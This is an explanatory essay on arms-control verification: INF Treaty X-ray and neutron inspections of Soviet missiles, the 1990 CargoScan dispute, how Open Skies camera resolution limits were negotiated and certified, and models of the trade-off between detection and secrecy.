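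CargoScan was designed to take those measurements through a closed canister. A cable pulled the railcar past a fixed X-ray source at 15 to 18 centimetres per second. The X-rays formed a thin vertical fan, about a centimetre wide at the railcar, and detectors recorded those that passed through. As the car moved, the readings built up a side view of the missile.

The memorandum limited that view in two directions. Along the missile, the scan took about 20 seconds and could cover only the 307 centimetres of the second stage's straight section, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. From top to bottom, the image had to leave out everything within 69.5 centimetres of the missile's centre line, so it showed only two narrow strips at the upper and lower edges of the stage. The omitted area is where a solid-fuel motor usually has its hollow core, and the shape of that core governs how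 the thrust rises and falls in flight.

The strips were enough to distinguish the SS-25's second stage from the SS-20's. They had to show four points, two at each end, where the curved ends of the SS-25's stage crossed the edge of the forbidden band. Inspectors could check the stage's length and diameter from these points and the outer edges. An SS-20's second stage would have reached only 4 centimetres into each strip, and its ends would have been in the wrong place or out of the picture. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres of the missile's length, which is coarse for studying a motor but ample for this comparison.

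The Soviet side had several ways to enforce the limits:

- It stuck markers on the outside of the railcar to show where the Americans had to switch the beam on and off.
- It supplied the figures for setting the height of the detectors, and confirmed the setting.
- It could put up a shield to keep X-rays off the rest of the missile.
- It placed radiation sensors on the railcar, inside and outside the permitted zone, which both sides read after each scan.

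If an X-ray image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it under Soviet observation and start again. They could not turn the machine on, even for a test, without giving notice. The erasure rule was a fallback, because most of the protection came from keeping X-rays away from the secret, much as the filter on the CORRTEX cable blocked the electromagnetic pulse. The Soviet Union therefore did not have to trust American software to hide anything.

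At Magna, the two governments chose not to use an X-ray machine. Soviet inspectors looked at the larger missile stages directly and measured them by hand. If either side ended that arrangement, the Soviet Union could install its own X-ray machine, with a resolution no better than 10 millimetres. The American choice makes sense if the outside of a rocket motor reveals less than the inside.

### The dispute of March 1990

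Technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990, and in February the Americans declared CargoScan ready. Soviet officials disagreed, raising concerns about storing images on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures, and X-ray safety. According to *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (Lifflander, 2015), they also worried about how the powerful X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and which design details the images might reveal.

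Only some of these objections concern intrusiveness. Damage to the fuel is a safety concern that a host could raise even about a machine that recorded nothing. The objection to the tape is about leakage. Both sides can look at a signed paper print and agree on what it shows, but a tape may hold data that an analyst at home could reprocess to extract more information.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The Americans measured the canister by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. The two governments agreed to move the railcar into a nearby inspection building, where both sides kept watch over it.

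On 9 March Soviet officials announced that the missile was leaving. The American commander invoked a treaty right, separate from the X-ray, to look inside up to eight canisters a year. Soviet staff took off the end cover, and the Americans shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. It left without an X-ray. Two more missiles left the same day after only manual inspection, over American objections, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

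The Soviet position had some basis, because the memorandum gave the two sides three months after installation to finish testing the sensors that would monitor the edges of the X-ray zone, and that period had not run out. But the memorandum excused a missile from scanning when the machine had broken down and nobody could repair it within four hours, and CargoScan had not broken down. Opening the first canister suggests that, at least in that case, the Soviet Union was protecting its motor design or its procedures rather than hiding an SS-20. The Americans classed the incident as a treaty "ambiguity" and not a violation.

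Delegations from Washington and Moscow spent five days at Votkinsk going through how CargoScan operated. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do everything the memorandum provided for. By the end of March it was scanning missiles. The dispute had delayed the inspectors by a few weeks and left three missiles unscanned, one of which they had seen for themselves.

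### Telling warheads apart without a picture

The same two missiles caused a second problem at Soviet bases. Inspectors could not see whether a canister on a launcher held an SS-25 or an SS-20, and they had no X-ray machine in the field. The negotiators decided to distinguish the missiles by their warheads, since the SS-25 carried one and the SS-20 three. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes this as the only verification provision in the treaty that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons.

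The instrument counted fast neutrons, which plutonium emits and which pass through a canister wall. Isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that measures those energies can identify the material in a weapon, which the neutron counter could not do. The negotiators did not consider any gamma-ray detector acceptable, although Fetter and colleagues later judged that gamma-ray inspections would not reveal a warhead's design in detail.

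Inspectors first needed to know what a genuine SS-25 looked like to the detector. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited two Soviet bases, one for each missile. The agreed procedure was as follows:

1. The Soviet side presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two of each.
2. Soviet staff took readings on a grid with points half a metre apart, on a plane just below the canister's front end, while the Americans watched. They took more along the top and up one side, for a possible total of 97 points.
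3. At each point they took two readings, and a third if the first two differed by more than 30%.
4. The Americans chose one canister of each type for the Soviet side to open, to confirm that it held the missile it was supposed to hold.

The last step protected the Americans against a false benchmark. Without it, the Soviet Union could have put an SS-20 in the SS-25 canister used to set the benchmark, and every hidden SS-20 would then have matched it.

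On a later visit, inspectors chose up to ten points from the grid and up to four along the top. If every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. For example, if the benchmark at some point was 100 counts, any reading from 50 to 150 would pass. If all the warheads were equally radioactive, an SS-20 would give something nearer 300. Real warheads differ, so the two sides first had to confirm that the missiles gave clearly different levels and patterns. Readings that were too low also failed, so a cheat who shielded the warheads would have had to match the benchmark at points the inspectors had not yet chosen.

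The wide margin was acceptable because a false alarm only led to someone opening a lid. By contrast, a wrong reading under the 150-kiloton test limit could lead one government to accuse the other of breaking a treaty.

Both governments kept signed copies of the benchmark readings, which mapped the neutrons around two types of Soviet missile. The readings did not give inspectors an image of the warhead, a list of its materials or a view of its shape, but an analyst could have tried to estimate something about the warheads from them. An information barrier that reported only "match" or "no match" would have revealed less, but both sides would have had to trust that it worked as claimed.

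### Choosing the limit by the feature

At both the factory and the bases, the negotiators first identified the single feature that separated the legal missile from the illegal one, rather than starting with the best available sensor and arguing about how much to degrade it. At Votkinsk that feature was the size of the second stage, and at the bases it was the pattern of neutrons, which differed between one warhead and three. The negotiators then let inspectors collect enough detail to check that feature and as little else as possible.

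It worked partly because the conditions were unusually good. Both missiles already existed, so the parties could measure real examples. The Soviet Union had already declared the SS-20's dimensions, so checking for them gave away nothing about that missile. The treaty also forbade a second lookalike stage, which guaranteed a difference to find.

Checking a single feature can also miss a violation. The neutron test could recognise a single warhead but not the type of missile carrying it, so an SS-20 refitted with a single SS-25 warhead might have passed. As a second check for that case, the treaty's inspectors could choose one canister at a base for the Soviet side to open after they had taken their readings, whatever the detector had shown.

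Inspectors later used the same kind of equipment for a narrower purpose under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. They used neutron detectors to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* traces these detectors back to the ones Sandia designed for the INF Treaty. Because inspectors expect to find no neutrons above the natural background, they need no benchmark from a real warhead, and the host does not have to hand over such a map.

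## Capability limits: how Open Skies negotiators fixed 30 centimetres

The INF negotiators could fit each sensor to a single feature because they knew which two missiles might come through the gate. But the Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory, where the same camera would photograph tanks, bombers, ports and private factories. Its negotiators therefore needed a general capability limit, an agreed ceiling on what a sensor may resolve, record or report. Ideally, such a limit allows the detail that verification needs but not the extra detail that an intelligence service would like.

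President Eisenhower proposed such flights to the Soviet Union in 1955, and Moscow rejected them as legalised espionage. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, partly to test Soviet willingness to cooperate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2000). NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began talks in February 1990. By the time foreign ministers signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

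The treaty's flights can help verify agreements that limit weapons, though the treaty itself limits none. The most pressing of these agreements was the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment. *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004) describes how the Soviet Union moved about 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns out of the area that treaty covered. Only national technical means could track them there, and most of the parties had none. *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1993) reported that many European states wanted to count armoured vehicles east of the Urals. To do that, an analyst must be able to tell a tank from a truck.

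### What each level of detail shows

Image analysts distinguish several tasks, from noticing that an object exists to studying how it works. Each task requires a finer ground resolution than the one before. Ground resolution is the smallest distance at which an airborne sensor shows two objects as separate. Dunay and colleagues reproduce a table of rough requirements that goes back to the 1950s. These are its figures for vehicles and aircraft.

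| Task | What the analyst learns | Vehicles | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A vehicle or aircraft is there | 1.5 m | 4.5 m |
| General identification | The vehicle is a tank and not a truck | 0.6 m | 1.5 m |
| Precise identification | The tank is a T-72 | 0.3 m | 1.0 m |
| Description | Exact dimensions and parts, such as the calibre of the gun | 0.06 m | 0.15 m |
| Technical analysis | How a specific piece of equipment is built | 0.045 m | 0.045 m |

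The treaty limits photographs to a resolution of 30 centimetres, but the parties measure resolution in an unusual way, and the limit is about 60 centimetres by the measure used in the table. That is exactly the resolution needed for general identification of vehicles, so an inspector can count tanks but cannot tell which model they are. Determining a gun's calibre would require a picture ten times sharper.

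The same 60 centimetres allows more detailed analysis of other objects. An analyst can recognise a model of aircraft at a resolution of only 1 metre, so an Open Skies photograph of an airfield shows which types of bomber or fighter are parked there. Missile sites and surface ships can be precisely identified at 60 centimetres. Describing a surfaced submarine, which analysts usually regard as intelligence work, requires only 1 metre. A single resolution limit allows different levels of analysis for objects of such different sizes, and the negotiators chose theirs with armoured vehicles in mind.

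None of the table's sources states which measure of resolution the figures use. Dunay and colleagues infer that it is the usual photographic one, because the table dates from a time when analysts worked only with film. If the figures used the treaty's measure instead, 30 centimetres would allow an inspector to identify the model of a tank. American officials told the Senate that identifying particular models would not be possible in most instances, which supports Dunay and colleagues' inference.

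### Bargaining over the sensors

The two sides agreed from the start that Open Skies aircraft should carry cameras and should not eavesdrop on communications, but they disagreed about nearly every other kind of sensor. In December 1989, NATO wanted to allow any imaging sensor and let each alliance decide how to share what it collected. The draft treaty that Western states brought to Budapest in May 1990 also listed air samplers, magnetometers, gravity meters and spectrometers. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of these instruments could have gathered evidence of activity inside a building, such as the manufacture of chemical weapons.

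The Soviet Union wanted only cameras. In April 1990 it accepted radar in principle, at a resolution of 10 metres, which would show little more than large structures. The table shows how far each side moved.

| Sensor | Soviet position | NATO position | Treaty limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic cameras | 30 cm | 7.5 cm | 30 cm |
| Infrared line scanner | None at first | 30 cm | 50 cm |
| Radar | None, then 10 m | 3 m | 3 m |
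| Air samplers, spectrometers and others | None | Allowed | Not allowed |

In August 1990 Secretary of State James Baker and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed that the flights should be able to observe in all weather, which in practice meant radar. The talks then stalled until after hardliners in Moscow failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. Soviet diplomats then had more room to compromise. They accepted infrared scanners and the 3-metre radar, and NATO gave up its longer list of sensors.

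American officials told the Senate that the United States and its allies had started from the idea that an analyst should be able to tell a tank from a truck, and that the 30-centimetre camera limit was enough for that. This explains why NATO could accept the Soviet figure, but not why it first asked for 7.5 centimetres. Even by the treaty's more lenient measure, 7.5 centimetres would have been sharp enough to identify a model of tank and describe an aircraft in detail. Such detail would have been useful for intelligence, but verification did not require it.

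Soviet officers knew that American satellites already took sharper pictures than the treaty would allow, but they objected to giving such pictures to everyone else. Under the treaty, any member can buy a copy of the images from any flight, so Turkey and Poland can also get a picture that a Norwegian crew takes of a Russian base. The chief American negotiator, John Hawes, suspected that Soviet officials also disliked greater openness for political reasons. Western governments worried that wide distribution might let detailed pictures reach terrorists.

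The East European states pushed the limit in the same direction because they no longer wanted to depend on Soviet equipment. They persuaded NATO that every member should have access to equally good sensors. The treaty therefore allows only sensors that all members can buy commercially. The United States would not export its best equipment, so it could not use that equipment on Open Skies flights.

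Export controls also explain the radar limit better than Soviet fears do. The treaty allows synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along the flight path and works at night and through cloud. The Soviet Union had wanted a coarser image, but the Senate committee reported that American concern about exporting the technology was the main reason for stopping at 3 metres. The Defense Nuclear Agency then had to develop a radar coarse enough to meet the limit. The treaty text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) equates this limit with 5 metres when analysts measure the distance at which two reflectors on the ground appear separate. Such a radar can find a ship or a large building but cannot reliably find a tank. Early test flights raised doubts about whether its pictures were worth the cost.

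An infrared scanner records heat, so it can show which vehicles have been running and how much fuel is in a tank. Soviet negotiators argued that heat images with a resolution of 30 centimetres would help someone plan an attack. The parties settled on 50 centimetres, for surfaces whose temperatures differ by 3 degrees Celsius, and barred the scanners for the first three years unless both the observing and the observed state agreed.

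Other rules limited the flights in ways that had nothing to do with resolution:

- The crew cannot send images from the aircraft while it is in the air.
- Covers block the sensors on the way to and from the observed country, and only someone outside the aircraft can remove them.
- The aircraft may not circle over one spot.
- The observed state learns the route about 24 hours before the flight, which gives it time to move sensitive equipment indoors.

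The Soviet military still feared hidden sensors, so Moscow insisted on the "taxi option", the right of the observed state to supply the aircraft. The United States and others accepted this on condition that, after a transition period, taxi aircraft carry every permitted sensor at the full treaty resolution, so that a host could not offer a plane with a bad camera. The resolution limit therefore became a minimum as well as a maximum for taxi flights.

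### How 30 centimetres came to mean 60

The treaty uses the traditional definition of ground resolution, which is the smallest distance at which two nearby objects can still be told apart. Analysts usually test it with a target of black bars on a white background. They find the narrowest bars that still appear separate in the photograph, then add the width of one bar to the width of the gap beside it. If those bars and gaps are each 30 centimetres wide, the resolution is 60 centimetres.

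The negotiators signed the treaty without agreeing on how to test a sensor's resolution. Some feared that a sensor might turn out sharper than its stated resolution, and the discussion of how to prevent this ran past the deadline. They left the matter to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, in which every party has a seat and can block a decision. On 29 June 1992, three months after the signing, the commission adopted Decision 3, which counts only the width of a bar on the test target. Analysts normally count the bar and the gap beside it, so a photograph they would rate at 60 centimetres has a resolution of 30 centimetres under the treaty.

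Dunay and colleagues write that the decision surprised many observers and disappointed many participants, who had expected better pictures. But a member of the German delegation and a German technical adviser told them that the negotiators apparently had the coarser standard in mind when they drafted the treaty. The Senate committee also treated the two figures as equivalent in 1993, writing that a resolution of 30 centimetres, or 60 by the usual measure, was enough to tell a tank from a truck. A 30-centimetre limit discussed in 1984 and 1985, in talks on reducing forces in central Europe, had the traditional meaning, and some Open Skies participants may have assumed that it still did.

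The choice of definition mattered most for identifying tank models. According to the table of tasks, a resolution of 30 centimetres is enough to recognise a T-72, while 60 centimetres shows only that the vehicle is a tank. The choice made no difference to the gun or antenna, because describing those parts requires 6 centimetres, which neither definition allowed. Hosts gained some protection for the composition of their forces, and inspectors lost the ability to distinguish a modern tank from an old one, even though the treaty's limit stayed at 30 centimetres.

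### Ten analysts and a painted target

A camera records finer detail on the ground from lower altitudes, and the film, the lens and the light also affect its resolution. The parties therefore turned the limit on detail into a limit on altitude. For each combination of camera, lens, film and filter, they work out the lowest height at which the resolution is no better than 30 centimetres, and the aircraft must not use that combination below that height.

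The treaty parties check that an aircraft's sensors comply with the 30-centimetre limit at a certification, which lasts up to seven days. Each party may send up to four people, and the state presenting the aircraft can limit the total to 40. The visitors examine the aircraft and its sensors on the ground. Then the aircraft makes at least five passes over a target painted with 19 pairs of black bars. The widest bars on the German target are 50 centimetres across and the narrowest 6.25, and each pair is about 11% narrower than the one before. Technicians measure the contrast using two larger panels, one black and one white.

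Ten analysts from different countries then study the negatives through a magnifier, and each picks the narrowest pair of bars that still appears as two. The measured resolution is the average of the eight answers left after the highest and lowest are discarded. This limits the effect of a partisan analyst, who might claim to see narrower bars to keep foreign cameras high, or only wider ones to bring them lower. If one of the eight answers is off by a single pair of bars, the average moves by less than 2%.

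The minimum altitude comes from the formula in Decision 3:

minimum altitude = average over all passes of [altitude of the pass × (30 ÷ measured resolution in centimetres) × (0.4 ÷ measured contrast)^0.45]

The first correction reflects the assumption that resolution worsens in proportion to height. If a camera at 1,000 metres resolves bars 20 centimetres wide at the standard contrast of 0.4, the contrast correction is 1 and the minimum altitude is 1,000 × 30 ÷ 20, or 1,500 metres. At that height, the camera should resolve bars 30 centimetres wide but no narrower.

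The second correction adjusts for the contrast between the black and white panels in the picture. Contrast is measured from 0, when the panels look the same, to 1, and a value of 0.4 means that the white panel is about 2.3 times as bright as the black one. Bars are easier to separate at high contrast, so a high-contrast test overstates the camera's performance. If the measured contrast in the example had been 0.5, the correction would be about 0.90, and the camera could fly as low as about 1,360 metres.

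The weather and errors in measuring altitude still affect the result, so the parties accept 25 to 35 centimetres. For the camera in the example, this is equivalent to flying at 1,250 to 1,750 metres. At a joint trial in Germany in 2001, a German and a French target with different bar spacing gave minimum altitudes that differed by 20%. The choice of target could therefore shift the limit by more than the 5-centimetre tolerance. Dunay and colleagues recommended that everyone use the same target design.

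Under these rules a sharper camera has to fly higher, so it can cover more ground in one pass but cannot deliver more detail. Flying high is a drawback when there is cloud, so some states deliberately reduce their cameras' sharpness. Ten NATO members that share a set of sensors for their transport aircraft fitted one camera with a blurring filter, which lets it work from as low as 786 metres. *When Better Resolution Is Not Good* (Simmons, 1996), a US Air Force paper, describes how engineers tried to hit the limit exactly, because pictures that are too blurry also waste a flight.

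Certification establishes what a camera can do, but the host also has to make sure that the crew stays above each sensor's minimum height. Its monitors fly on the aircraft and can forbid the use of a sensor below that height. The Senate committee noted that checking the height above ground and the angle of each camera during a flight would not be easy. It also found no agreed way, short of force, to stop observers from leaving with pictures they should not have taken. The rules reduce the temptation to take such pictures, because the film stays sealed until both sides are present and the host gets a copy.

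### What analysts saw at an air base

Heric, Lucas and Devine (1996), in *The Open Skies Treaty*, tested how the intelligence value of aerial images changes with resolution. They used images of Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, taken from a NASA aircraft in 1986, when B-52 bombers, tankers and ground-attack aircraft were parked there. They blurred 2.5-metre images from an electronic scanner in steps to 30 metres by averaging neighbouring pixels. The sharpest image, at 0.3 metres, was a scanned photograph from a mapping camera on the same flight. Experienced image analysts worked from the blurriest image to the sharpest, judging at each step how useful it would be for Open Skies.

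The value of the pictures began to climb at about 10 metres and rose steeply as the resolution approached 0.3 metres. Analysts rated pictures at 0.3 metres as having "very high intelligence value". They could identify types of aircraft, see people at work, examine paint schemes and small structural details, and recognise equipment on vehicles and buildings. Thermal images at 3 metres had moderate value, though they could show how much fuel was in an aircraft. Radar images at about 5 metres had low value.

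Spitzer (2018) writes in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* that the negotiators wanted to allow general identification of vehicles and aircraft without showing features such as a tank's antenna. The Senate committee concluded that flights over the United States would probably reveal little or no sensitive defence information beyond what the government was willing to show.

The study included no pictures between 2.5 metres and 0.3 metres, so it cannot show where in that range the value became very high. It doesn't state how its 0.3 metres was measured. If the figure follows the usual photographic measure, the picture was about twice as sharp as the treaty allows. The analysts saw pictures of the same base in order of increasing sharpness, so by the last one they already knew what was there.

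Even so, the finding about aircraft agrees with the table of tasks, which lists 1 metre as enough to identify a model. The treaty excludes detail on tanks much better than detail on aircraft. Detail also depends on more than resolution. Open Skies cameras take overlapping pictures, which an analyst can view in pairs to see the scene in three dimensions and measure the height of objects. Cameras that point sideways can look under roof overhangs, and Heric and colleagues warned that they could see through open hangar doors.

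The analysts and the senators also asked different questions. Heric and colleagues compared Open Skies pictures with those from commercial satellites, the best-known of which then had a resolution of 10 metres. The committee asked what rivals would learn beyond what the United States had already accepted they would know. Russia had its own spy satellites. Because the United States did too, the committee expected the treaty to give it little new information about Russia. A Defense Department witness said that countries without satellites could learn a considerable amount.

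The committee's confidence depended both on the resolution limit and on the warning before each flight, which would let bases cover equipment, move it indoors or postpone a test. Such precautions are easy for a military base that knows what it has to hide. Private companies had no comparable system, and the committee admitted that it didn't know how far the flights might expose their trade secrets. Heric and colleagues also saw a risk of industrial spying. The resolution limit was designed to protect tanks rather than factories, and the government's only answer in 1993 was to work out a plan for warning companies.

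### Digital cameras and better satellites

The treaty entered into force only on 1 January 2002, largely because Russia took until 2001 to ratify it. Before then, the parties flew about 350 trial missions. In 2004 the best commercial satellites had a resolution of 60 centimetres, twice as coarse as Open Skies film. The two figures are comparable because satellite companies quote the width of one pixel on the ground, which corresponds to the treaty's measure. According to Spitzer, the best commercial satellites had matched that film by 2018, and The Fulcrum reports that commercial images now show more detail than the treaty permits.

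The parties did not change the 30-centimetre limit in response, although the commission could have done so by consensus, without amending the treaty. Film was disappearing from commercial aerial photography, however, and in May 2010 the commission adopted rules for digital cameras after years of work on how to certify them. The new cameras could record up to five channels: red, green, blue, black-and-white and near infrared, which is light just beyond what people can see.

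The video camera on Germany's first Open Skies aircraft had a filter to block near infrared, which the parties had not yet permitted. Near infrared shows disturbed vegetation, which can reveal a buried minefield. Once the parties allowed it, the resolution limit stayed at 30 centimetres, but a picture could show things that a black-and-white picture of the same resolution would miss. When the US Senate approved the treaty in 1993, it required the president to notify it of any proposed sensor improvement at least 30 days before he agreed to it.

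Russia was the first to use the new rules, certifying a digital camera in 2014 and flying with it from that July, while the United States and most others still used film. The imbalance led to a dispute in September 2018, when inspectors met at Kubinka, near Moscow, to certify two new Russian aircraft and their digital cameras. The aircraft could not begin observation flights until every attending delegation had signed, and all but the American one did. On 19 September, about a week after the event ended, the United States announced that it was ready to sign. It didn't publish its reasons for the delay, so outsiders can't tell whether it had found a fault in the cameras or was using its signature to put pressure on Russia.

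At that time, Defense Secretary James Mattis wanted American aircraft to catch up with Russia's, and Congress approved $222 million for two new ones. But it blocked spending on them until the president certified that the United States had imposed countermeasures for Russian violations. It also barred American diplomats from using public money to take part in decisions on infrared and radar sensors unless Russia was in full compliance. The infrared and radar limits that negotiators had fought over in 1990 and 1991 were still unused. All observation flights up to 2018 had taken place in daylight, and Germany was still planning what would be the first certified aircraft with an infrared camera.

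By then the parties were arguing more about where aircraft could fly than about what they could see. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also refused flights within 10 kilometres of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent states, arguing that the treaty forbids flights that close to the border of a country outside it. According to SIPRI, the United States and other parties rejected that reading. The parties flew no observation missions in 2018 because Georgia would not accept a distribution of flights that included a Russian one over its territory.

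The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, and left six months later. Janes reports that Washington cited repeated Russian violations, including the restrictions along the Georgian border. Russia announced its own withdrawal in January 2021, and President Putin signed the withdrawal law that June, after the Biden administration said it would not rejoin. Russia left on 18 December 2021, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

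Satellites made it easier for the United States and Russia to leave, since each could photograph the other without asking permission. Smaller states had more to lose. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* points out that satellites can supply the same information or better, but not every party has them. Aircraft can also fly under clouds that block a satellite's camera. Open Skies images are hard to dispute because both sides are present when the crew takes and processes them, and the Wilson Quarterly (2021) adds that this matters more as digital forgery gets easier. These advantages don't depend on having the sharpest images.

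The treaty remains in force for more than 30 states. Its commission still meets every month in Vienna and reviews the distribution of flights each year, according to the *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Belarus, which had shared a flight quota with Russia, still takes part. But the 30-centimetre limit no longer applies to flights over Russia or the United States. The negotiators had most wanted to make these two countries' forces visible, and each country had agreed to accept up to 42 flights a year.

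## The trade-off as a curve: finding a setting both sides accept

The Open Skies negotiators could have chosen a different resolution for their cameras, which would have changed both the inspectors' chance of recognising a tank and how much the hosts had to worry about. Any sensor with an adjustable setting poses the same choice. Plotting the chance of catching a violation against the amount of secret information that leaks, with one point for each setting, produces a curve. The inspector has a minimum detection probability it will accept, and the host has a maximum leakage it will tolerate. They can agree on a setting only if some point on the curve satisfies both.

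### An invented scanner

Suppose a treaty bans one model of missile and allows another that is 3 centimetres shorter. Inspectors scan closed canisters with a machine whose readings have a random error, or noise, of 1 centimetre, so about two-thirds of readings fall within a centimetre of the true length. The scan also shows, with the same noise, the thickness of an internal part. That thickness is secret and irrelevant to the treaty. Foreign analysts can already estimate it, give or take 2 centimetres.

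The inspectors accept a false alarm on 5% of legal missiles. If the errors follow a bell curve, the alarm threshold must be 1.64 centimetres above the legal length. A banned missile reads 3 centimetres too long on average, so it escapes detection only if noise shortens its reading by more than 1.36 centimetres. This happens about 9% of the time, so the detection probability is about 91%.

Engineers measure leakage in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. When the secret and the noise both follow bell curves, a single reading leaks:

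leakage in bits = ½ × log₂[1 + (spread of the secret ÷ noise)²]

With a spread of 2 centimetres and noise of 1 centimetre, the result is ½ × log₂ 5, or about 1.16 bits. The analysts' uncertainty about the thickness shrinks from 2 centimetres to about 0.9.

If the host insists on doubling the noise, the inspectors have to raise the alarm threshold to 3.29 centimetres to keep false alarms at 5%. That is above the typical reading for a banned missile, so detection falls to about 44%. The added noise also reduces leakage to 0.5 bits. The table gives more settings.

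| Noise | Detection probability | Leakage | Analysts' remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | Over 99.9% | 2.04 bits | 0.5 cm |
| 1 cm | 91% | 1.16 bits | 0.9 cm |
| 1.2 cm | 80% | 0.96 bits | 1.0 cm |
| 1.5 cm | 64% | 0.74 bits | 1.2 cm |
| 2 cm | 44% | 0.50 bits | 1.4 cm |
| 3 cm | 26% | 0.27 bits | 1.7 cm |

At the low-noise end of this curve, halving the noise from 1 centimetre to 0.5 adds less than 9 percentage points of detection but leaks another 0.88 bits. The host may reasonably wonder why an inspector would ask it to give up so much for so little extra assurance.

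If the inspector requires at least an 80% chance of detection and the host accepts a leak of at most 1 bit, the two sides can agree on any noise between about 1.15 and 1.2 centimetres. If the host accepts only half a bit, the noise must be at least 2 centimetres, which is too much to meet the inspector's requirement. The parties could still reach a deal by changing what counts as a significant violation. If only missiles 6 centimetres too long counted, a scanner with 2 centimetres of noise would catch 91% of them and leak only half a bit.

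Negotiators can rarely draw such a curve, because the host doesn't know how much foreign analysts have already worked out. Measuring disclosure in bits also weights every secret equally, though a host would much rather reveal half a bit about a missile's casing than half a bit about how to shoot it down.

### When the floor is above the ceiling

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty, or how much espionage, a government could accept, and neither came from seismology. The two sides also disagreed on other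 points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of deadlock is common enough to explain much of the world's military spending. Their argument has five steps:

1. Arming is expensive, and rivals could save the money by agreeing in advance on whatever outcome an arms race would produce. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016.
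2. Fear of secret cheating cannot explain why they don't agree, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side look.
3. The other side has to look closely enough that cheating would not pay. This is the floor.
4. Looking reveals other things too, such as how best to attack the base that inspectors are visiting. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. This is the ceiling.
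5. If the floor is above the ceiling, the two states make no deal, although both would gain from one.

The third step has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a secret effort to build weapons costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future payoffs, a state will comply if

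[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying, and G is what the cheater gains by ending up armed instead of being punished. The bracket is the chance that the other side finds out, either because the weapons now exist or because monitoring exposed the work first. The left-hand side is therefore the expected loss of the reward, and the right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating.

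With invented values of 10 for S, 40 for G, 1 for k and 10% for λ, monitoring has to expose at least 22% of unfinished efforts in each period. If the weapons are twice as valuable (G = 80), it has to expose at least 67%.

Banning a weapon outright makes each sighting stronger evidence of a violation, as it did under the INF Treaty. But Coe and Vaynman conclude that a total ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a secret weapon changes the balance of power more when nobody else has one.

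The fourth step depends on the inspecting state being unable to commit itself not to use what its inspectors learn. Such a promise is worth little once the information is at home and war looks profitable. Coe and Vaynman show that without this problem a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The host could accept monitoring so thorough that the other side would learn of any cheating at once. The other side would then respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by signing, and both would save the cost of the arms race.

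### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three settings. The first is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing largely on Gregory Koblentz's research, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect his own life. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors had to examine both, but the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or to sites tied to his security. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

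Some scholars reply that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had nothing. Coe and Vaynman answer that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did settle the question, and at modest cost. That shows the facts were discoverable. But the group worked after Saddam's government had fallen, so its success also shows that the necessary access far exceeded what he would accept.

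Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Conscripts and civilian aircraft could go to war at short notice, and France would not accept limits on armies or air forces without inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few weapons it had. One minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France, a friend, that Britain lacked the forces to keep its promise to defend it.

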